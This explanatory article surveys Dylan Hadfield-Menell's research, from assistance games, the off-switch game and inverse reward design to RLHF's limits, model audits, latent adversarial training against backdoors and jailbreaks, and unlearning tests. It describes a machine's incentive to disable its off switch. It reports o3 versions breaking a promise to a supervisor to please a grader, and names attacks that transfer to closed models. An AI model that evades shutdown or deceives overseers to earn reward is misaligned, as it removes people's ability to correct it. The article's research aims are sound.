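# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's move from assistance games to testing and auditing language models

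## The formal models: assistance games, the off-switch game and inverse reward design

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on value alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that pursue the goals their users, their designers and society actually have. He began his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, working on robot planning software that had to work out both the order of household tasks and the arm movements for each one. He recounted in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, that his adviser Stuart Russell returned from a sabbatical about a year later thinking about AI safety, and that after roughly another year of discussion he made it his own main subject. Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel also supervised him. He joined MIT in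 2021.

Hadfield-Menell's best-known Berkeley papers are mathematical models of machines that are uncertain about what people want. Since the move, his group has mostly published on the limits of training from human feedback, outside audits, robustness, and removing dangerous knowledge from language models. In 2025 it returned to the older models, with language models as the machines. How far the work changed, and the reasons he has given, depend partly on what the early theory established and what problems it had.

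### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The early models start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step planning in AI. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which scores outcomes and so defines the system's goal. A solution is a policy, a choice of action for every state, and the best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards. The model takes the reward function as given, but in practice an engineer writes it and can get it wrong. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

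Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the need to write a reward function by hand. An algorithm observes what a person does and infers the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identified two flaws in giving a machine a reward function learned this way. The first is that a robot that observes someone's morning craving for coffee and adopts the same reward will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the machine's objective the person's reward, so that it uses what it learns to make coffee for them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that observes the morning routine and the next day makes the coffee while the person is still washing. The second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if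 nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) turns the Markov decision process into a two-player game between a person and a machine. At the start, a parameter, θ, is drawn at random and determines the reward function. The person sees θ, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The machine can score well only by learning what the person cares about, and the person gains by making that easy to learn. CIRL is the simplest formal version of an assistance game, a model in which a person knows the goal and a machine must learn it while helping to achieve it.

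A small example in the paper shows how strong the incentive to teach can be. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a machine makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who looks only at their own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's output is worth 0.02 less, but the machine's is worth about 4 more. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A person who ignored the machine would do so only at exactly 0.5. Teaching also helped in simulated grid navigation across 500 randomly drawn reward functions,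 where the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

The best joint strategy assumes that the person and machine can coordinate beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational, but coordination is a separate problem. Hadfield-Menell described that problem to AXRP as a tension between information and robustness. If the person and machine share a code, the person can convey almost anything about their goals, but if their codes differ slightly, there is no limit to how badly the machine may do. Imitation conveys less information, but its failures are less severe.

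### The off-switch game

"We can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers to worries about superintelligent machines, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined that reply with a one-round assistance game. The machine can take a particular action at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's payoff is the person's utility, which it may be unsure about.

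Take an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *p* | 10(1 − *p*) | −10*p* | 6 − 10*p* |

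Deferring to a faultless person is the best choice because that person presses the switch exactly when the action would do harm. If the person makes mistakes at rate *p*, the advantage shrinks, and deferring beats acting only while *p* is below 0.4. If the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring yields 10(1 − *p*). That is less than 10 for any error rate above zero, so the machine does better by disabling the switch, even without an instinct for survival.

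The theorem assumes that the person is rational. Deferring is then never worse than the machine's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage equals the smaller of the expected gain in the good cases and the expected harm avoided in the bad ones. Here those are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4, the gap between 6 and 2 in the table. A corollary covers a machine that is certain of the person's preferences, for which deferring is optimal only if the person is rational. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell as a fellow of its AI2050 programme, wrongly says that the "only solution" is to convince the machine that the human is perfectly rational. That condition comes from the corollary and applies only when the machine is certain of the person's preferences.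 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend leaving the machine uncertain about its objective.

"The Off-Switch Game" models human error with "noisy rationality", under which people err more often when less is at stake, rather than with a fixed rate *p*. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of deferring is a first term minus a second. The first is the variance of the belief multiplied by how strongly, on average, the person's decision responds to the action's true value. The second is the size of the machine's best estimate multiplied by the chance that the person overrules it. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its goal is clear and the toddler has poor judgement.

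A designer also can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

Others have since tested the result under different assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and criticises the original's assumptions of a bell curve and noisy rationality as typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people with several kinds of bounded rationality and again found that a machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. Uncertainty therefore still looks central, though the exact thresholds depend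 on the model. A more important restriction is that the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal in the original game. If another source were available, the machine might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the paper had "not really" persuaded its critics, and that many of them had moved on to other concerns. For the other side, he pointed listeners to a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, probably *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), which opens with a complaint about "hysteria" over how powerful AI will become and how quickly. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), Brooks counts AI that "has values different from ours and might try to destroy us" among the things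 that are not going to happen. Brooks is disputing a forecast, whereas the theorem describes what a machine that maximises expected utility would gain by bypassing people, if it could. He does have a point about how little follows for real machines, since the game gives the machine the power to disable its switch without showing how it would get it. But to overturn the result about incentives he would have to challenge the game's assumptions, and doubting that such machines will arrive does not do that.

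### Inverse reward design

The off-switch game assumes that the machine is uncertain, but leaves open what it should be uncertain about when an engineer has written down a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the written function as evidence about the true reward function, and only for the environment in which the engineer designed it.

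In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. Her training maps contain dirt and grass, but once in use, the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the score her reward function gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the score literally may drive into it.

To fix this, the robot assumes that Alice was more likely to choose a reward function that led to better behaviour on the training maps, as judged by what she truly wanted. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over true reward functions from her choice. No training map had lava on it, so a function that punishes lava and one that rewards it would have led to the same driving on those maps. The robot therefore learns something about grass and dirt from her choice, but remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

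Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot handle this uncertainty by planning for the worst case. It draws a sample of plausible reward functions and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If it averaged over them, the uncertainty would not keep it off the lava. For example, if lava were as likely to be worth +10 as −10, the average would be 0 and the robot would take the short cut across.

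Adding the same constant to every score in a reward function does not change the behaviour it favours, so the inference cannot determine the constant. This is a problem for worst-case planning, which compares scores between reward functions, because arbitrary constants can then decide which function looks worst. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt "totally failed" and that he needed a long time to see why. The fix is to choose a reference point on which all the candidate functions must agree. This choice determines what the robot does when it is unsure, and someone has to make it in advance because the robot cannot derive it from its own uncertainty. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay there. If it is typical behaviour in training, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. The second option worked best in their tests, where a route like those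 in training usually existed.

On simulated maps with 5% lava, the robot entered lava less often than one that followed Alice's reward function literally. It did so even when it had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements per square, though all the methods did much worse when the robot used a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method can recover the true reward function only if one of the candidates is close to it.

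### Missing features and the limits of obedience

Earlier the same year, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when a condition of that kind fails. Their model extends the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, the person orders one of ten actions. The machine estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then either obeys or takes an action it rates more highly. If the machine's model of the person is correct and the person sometimes errs, the best such machine outperforms one that always obeys. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are optimal.

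Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the worry with Hadfield-Menell that a machine will eventually have learned everything human behaviour can teach it. Pressing the off switch would then give it no new information, so it would have no reason to defer. This would return it to the situation Nate Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, in which a designer can at best make the machine indifferent to being off. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if people's preferences drift, because there would always be more to learn. He also said that if the inference was set up correctly and the uncertainty had truly gone, an off switch would be unnecessary.

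The first reply works only if the designer allows for drift, but θ is fixed in the original CIRL game. The second depends entirely on the word "correctly". He seems to have recognised the weakness, since he went on to say that it is probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour approaches a fully rational policy.

Milli and colleagues had simulated what happens when a machine considers too many or too few features, the aspects of an action that determine its value. Extra features did little harm. The machine obeyed somewhat more than necessary but still achieved the full benefit of acting on its own judgement. Leaving out features the person cared about was far worse. The machine obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a machine that simply followed orders.

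To see why, suppose three actions score −1, 0 and +1 on both of the features the machine knows about. No weighting of those features makes the middle action the single best one. If the person orders it because it is best on a third feature, the machine can only treat the order as a mistake, and more such orders will not change that conclusion. The machine ends up "confidently wrong", as Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP.

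The study includes a partial safeguard for a machine that uses maximum likelihood, meaning that it adopts whatever preferences make the person's orders most probable. With the right features, such a machine should follow nearly every first order. It can therefore obey for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and check how many of them it would have followed had each come first. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, it probably lacks features and should keep obeying. With missing features, a machine with this check did better than one without it, and with the right features it lost nothing in the long run. But Hadfield-Menell conceded on the podcast that behaviour alone sometimes cannot show whether a strange order comes from the person's error or from a gap in the machine's model. Telling them apart takes what he calls normative information, which is about which outcomes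 are good rather than what will happen.

### Optimising an incomplete proxy

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts that cannot provide for every eventuality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) gave the comparison a mathematical form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS conference that examines how much harm a missing feature can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine receives a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what the person wants, that includes only some of them. Resources are finite, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another.

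Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only, and no attribute can fall below zero. The machine then raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. In the paper's simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below where it began. The same happened with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

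The general theorem is that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually reduce the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical where returns diminish. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises the proxy as far as possible. If the omitted attributes have a minimum, such as zero in the example, the loss is limited. A machine that stops early may also do some good on balance.

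Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. The machine could hold every attribute outside the proxy constant, but it would need to know what those attributes are. Alternatively, the person could update the proxy at regular intervals to name the attributes that matter most to them in the current state of the world, or switch the machine off. This second remedy yields steady improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to the time between updates, and does not interfere with the updates. The last condition raises the off-switch problem again. The improvement is guaranteed until the person's most important attributes matter equally to them. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

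The model caps how many attributes a proxy can include at once, but it lets the person pick any of them. A real platform can pick only attributes it can measure, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure. Updating the proxy therefore protects people only from harms that somebody notices and can measure in time.

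## Surveys and policy papers on human feedback and outside audits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a proxy objective learned from people's ratings instead of one written by an engineer. By 2023 it had become the main way to turn a language model trained on internet text into an assistant like ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2025 Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a survey of RLHF's weaknesses, two papers arguing for outside scrutiny of AI developers, and an index of what developers disclose about their systems. Surveys and position papers organise other people's findings and argue for rules but test little, so they are only as reliable as their reasoning and the studies they cite. The index contains new data on what developers publish, but not on how their systems behave.

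### How RLHF works

The developer first has the model write answers and asks people to rate them, usually by choosing the better of two.

The second step is to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to predict those choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the ratings.

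In the third step, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because without it models often learn to write nonsense that scores well.

Training with human feedback is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they couldn't write one, let alone define "good" in a formula.

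### The 2023 survey

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues sorted 23 problems by the step of RLHF in which they arise. They called a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
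|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting ratings | 6 | 4 | People judge work on difficult tasks poorly |
| Fitting the reward model | 1 | 4 | One reward function cannot represent people who disagree |
| Training the language model | 4 | 2 | A model can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 | |

Casper and colleagues give the example of a tractable problem in which a robotic hand was trained to grasp an object using people's ratings of flat images. The hand instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, because the raters could not tell this from grasping. Another camera angle might have fixed that. But sometimes raters have all the information and still judge badly. In a 2022 study that the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues admit that the line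 between the two categories is not sharp.

Disagreement between people is a fundamental problem because the standard mathematics assumes a single person with a single reward function. In three studies of RLHF systems, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B because their values differ. A reward model fitted to these ratings scores A about 0.85 higher than B. The gap would be the same if everyone preferred A but chose wrongly 30% of the time. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a minority's values from carelessness, and collecting more ratings would only make the 70% estimate more precise. The third step then pushes the language model towards A for everyone.

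Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. In the survey's example, raters always value A at 1. B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average rating would be 4.

Modeling each rater separately or tuning a model to each user would help, but if two groups want incompatible things from the same system, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group. Casper and colleagues recommend studying that decision with social choice theory, the branch of economics that deals with voting and other ways of combining preferences.

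A second fundamental problem is that people can be misled. The reward model learns what raters approve of, which is only a proxy for what is good for them. If a confident wrong answer earns better ratings than a hesitant right one, the language model can raise its score by sounding sure. New ratings don't solve this, because raters can still be misled in the same way. Testing the reward model doesn't reliably expose the problem either, since the usual test is whether people approve of the results. The survey cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete proxies as a reason to expect such failures by default, but it describes RLHF's contribution to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as still unclear.

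The survey also presents the older theory of assistance games as a way to analyse RLHF. In an assistance game, asking a person for a rating is one of the machine's possible actions, so a researcher can study when the machine should ask and which question would teach it most. The proposed improvements include keeping the machine uncertain about the learned reward and having it avoid risks, as in inverse reward design.

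Finally, the survey proposes that developers disclose how they chose and trained raters, how they selected the examples, what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked its quality. They would also report how they modelled disagreement, which would show whether they had treated minority views as noise. They would include test results for the reward model and the finished system, covering dangerous abilities such as deceiving people, along with audit findings, expected failures and plans for monitoring. If publishing a detail could help others build dangerous systems, the developer could give it to auditors privately.

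### What later work changes

The survey describes the field as it was in 2023. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning in which an automated grader scores the model's output. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training teaches a model to please its grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty; in those for the other, the two preferences are swapped.

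The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A summary post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

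These results support the survey's warning that a model may learn to pursue the reward process itself. The evidence about RLHF is indirect, because the run did not use RLHF as the survey defines it. The results suggest that replacing human raters with software does not remove the problem, although raters' limited time and attention matter less when software can check an answer.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues recommended several layers of protection that fail in different ways, with safety evaluations as one layer. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to please graders may also do well on a safety evaluation. Training and evaluation could therefore fail together. Casper and colleagues had acknowledged that independent layers might be hard to find.

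### What auditors need to see

Someone who can only chat with the finished model cannot see much of what the survey recommends that developers disclose. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that audits (assessments of an AI system against stated criteria) therefore need more than this access to be rigorous. They distinguished five kinds of access.

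| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any query | Standard tests, hand-written attacks and automated searches for failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Faster attacks, study of what the model represents, and attempts to bring out hidden abilities |
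| De facto white-box | The ability to run any test on the model without copying its parameters | The same tests as white-box access |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing failures to their causes and choosing better tests |

The case for white-box access is clearest for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. An auditor with black-box access has to find them by trying many inputs, while one with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how to change an input to make failure more likely. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an openly available model, then trying the same text on those closed models.

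White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor's queries can turn up cases where a model panders to users' politics, but no finite number of queries can rule pandering out. It would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. However, a failed attempt to find that information might only mean that the method was too weak, and the paper describes such methods as imperfect. Further training tests for hidden abilities more directly, because a small number of examples can bring back behaviour that a developer tried to remove.

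Auditors with outside-the-box access can find problems at their source. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

The best argument for query-only testing is that it measures what the system will do in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that it works on any kind of model, is easy to repeat and carries less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that attacks written by people are among the most effective. An auditor who only needs to show that a system fails may therefore need only queries. The two papers are compatible, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when an auditor needs more.

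The o3 experiment required more than black-box access. If researchers state a grader's preference in a query, a model may recognise the test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by training the beliefs into the model. The 2024 paper said that outside evaluators of leading closed models were known to have had only black-box access and limited documentation. That claim is now out of date, because staff of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the experiment with OpenAI on unfinished versions of o3, though as joint research rather than an independent audit.

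Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- Auditors could run tests through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. They might first write the tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one.
- Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
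- Contracts and law could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

They argue that these measures would reduce the risk of a leak to about what a company accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements to support it. The technical safeguards matter most, because punishment can only deter leaks, and these safeguards were unfinished. Some outputs that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, and nobody had yet designed an interface that was secure, flexible and comprehensive enough.

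### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Without legal requirements, developers have strong reasons to limit what auditors see. A common objection to such requirements is that governments should wait for evidence of harm. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing.

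They first argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers can study a model's openly prejudiced statements more easily than its subtler associations. An unprecedented disaster leaves no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Companies that regulation would affect also fund or carry out much of the research. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

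The second argument separates what the paper calls substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Mandatory records matter because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since the documents could be used against them in court.

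Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would be a burden by saying that leading developers have already promised many of the same measures. They also respond to the objection that the rules would lead to stricter regulation, saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

A better reply is that the proposed rules also need evidence. Promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind show little about the cost to smaller developers, and companies might produce paperwork that nobody learns from. The paper partly answers this by proposing to let regulators and courts examine the records and compare them with those of other developers. Its opponents also agree with it more than its tone suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, its main example, wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, but they too called for a registry,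 evaluations and incident reporting. The paper's argument is convincing for cheap measures such as registration, but less so for compulsory outside audits, which cost more and may find little if access is poor.

### Disclosure and auditing in practice

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of what developers disclose without such rules. It documents 67 agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement) as of 31 December 2024, using public information and correspondence with developers. Of these, 47 had published documentation and 33 had released code, but only 13 had a public safety policy. Five had published results of internal safety tests, and six had published results of external ones. Only 36% of developers replied to requests for corrections, so some tests may be missing from the index.

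The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents in more depth. Hadfield-Menell was not a co-author. The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Those three make up 10% of the agents, compared with 9% in the first edition, but the inclusion criteria changed too much for the figures to show a trend. Both editions measure disclosure, and a developer could publish a test that was not very rigorous. Even so, the second edition concentrates on prominent products, which one would expect to receive the most outside testing.

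In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, although China, the EU and South Korea partly required them. The United States has a government centre for AI safety, but its independence is in question. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

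The US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The wording Reuters quotes also leaves open whether the auditors can examine the models' internals and training records or only send the models queries.

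## Experiments on language models: robustness, unlearning and asking about goals

When testers find an input that makes a model misbehave, the developer can train the model to respond well to it, but that may do nothing about the failures testers miss. In 2024 and 2025, Hadfield-Menell and his collaborators studied a training method aimed at these missed failures, and tested whether models that seem to have lost dangerous knowledge still have it. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote all the papers on this work. Separately, Hadfield-Menell and his student Rachel Ma applied assistance games to language models.

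### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training changes a model's inputs in whatever way most harms its performance, then trains the model to do well anyway. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change inside the model. A neural network works in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, its activations, which represent what the network has computed so far. Researchers pick a layer and treat everything up to it as one function, *f*, and everything after it as another, *g*. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this objective:

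min over *w* of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is the desired output, and *w* is the model's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from yᵢ. The inner step holds the parameters fixed and searches for the disturbance δᵢ, no larger than ε, that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model produces the desired output despite the disturbance. Training repeats the two steps over many examples.

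If someone has planted a backdoor, so that a secret phrase makes the model behave harmfully, a developer is unlikely to guess the phrase. But the phrase works by pushing the model's activations into some state, and disturbing the activations directly might produce a similar one. Casper and colleagues expected this to be easier than searching through inputs, because a network's later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form. However, no real input can produce some of the states reached this way, so part of the training may guard against failures that could never happen.

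The first tests gave mixed results. In an image classifier with eight planted backdoors, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for the four backdoors triggered by a patch added to the picture. The advantage was only 1.5% for the four backdoors triggered by something already in the picture, and about 1% in a text classifier. In the language model Llama 2 7B, LAT removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other. Some settings of both methods strengthened the backdoors. This is a serious problem because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training has weakened or strengthened the backdoor.

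In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the inner step of LAT to search for the disturbance that brings the model closest to a particular bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request, rather than one that makes the output worse in general. They added this targeted form of LAT to existing methods for three problems: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), backdoors and unlearning.

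| Test | Original model | Existing method | Existing method with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the most effective of six jailbreak tests (Llama 3 8B) | 49% | 14% | 7% |
| Safety score when one backdoor's trigger is present (higher is better) | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy on dangerous biology questions after unlearning and brief retraining (Zephyr 7B; guessing scores 25%) | 63% | 50% | 43% |

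Ordinary performance fell only slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the jailbreak-resistant Llama 3 scored 61.3%, against 63.8% for the original. In the other two cases in the table, performance fell by about one percentage point or less compared with the existing method alone. On Llama 2, the LAT model matched or beat a leading defence on all but one measure. It used more than 700 times less computation by one count, and about 36 times fewer hours on graphics processors.

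Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama 3 defence. They had also hoped that LAT would remove the internal machinery behind bad behaviour, and wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. The retraining results in the last row of the table give reason for doubt. Brief retraining on very little data closed 75% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning was done without LAT, and 60% when it was done with LAT. The models could hardly have learned the subject from scratch on so little data, which suggests that unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place.

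### What unlearning leaves behind

A developer can get a misleading picture of unlearning by choosing a convenient test. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books by training it on versions of the text in which generic terms replaced names and other specific details. They measured success with a "familiarity" score, based on GPT-4's judgments of how well the model continued passages related to the books. The score fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the same model in eight other ways.

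| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the forgetting carry over to Spanish and Russian? | Yes, though the original model did poorly in both |
| Do jailbreak prompts bring knowledge back? | Modestly |
| Do short passages or summaries in the prompt bring back other knowledge? | Yes, some |
| Does further training on excerpts bring it back? | With 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, familiarity came close to the original level |
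| Can the model answer trivia questions? | About as well as the original, and better when the answers were short |
| Can a simple classifier read the answers from the activations? | Yes, as accurately as in the original for easy questions |
| Does unlearning work better than telling the original model to act ignorant? | Yes |
| Did the model lose knowledge of related subjects? | Yes, including English mythology and the making of the films |

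The trivia result is the most damaging because it needed no attack. Text full of Harry Potter terms gets a high familiarity score, and the training had taught the model to avoid those terms. The model could therefore do badly on this proxy for knowledge without losing the knowledge. The retraining result is weaker evidence, because a tenth of the books could teach a model a good deal that it never knew.

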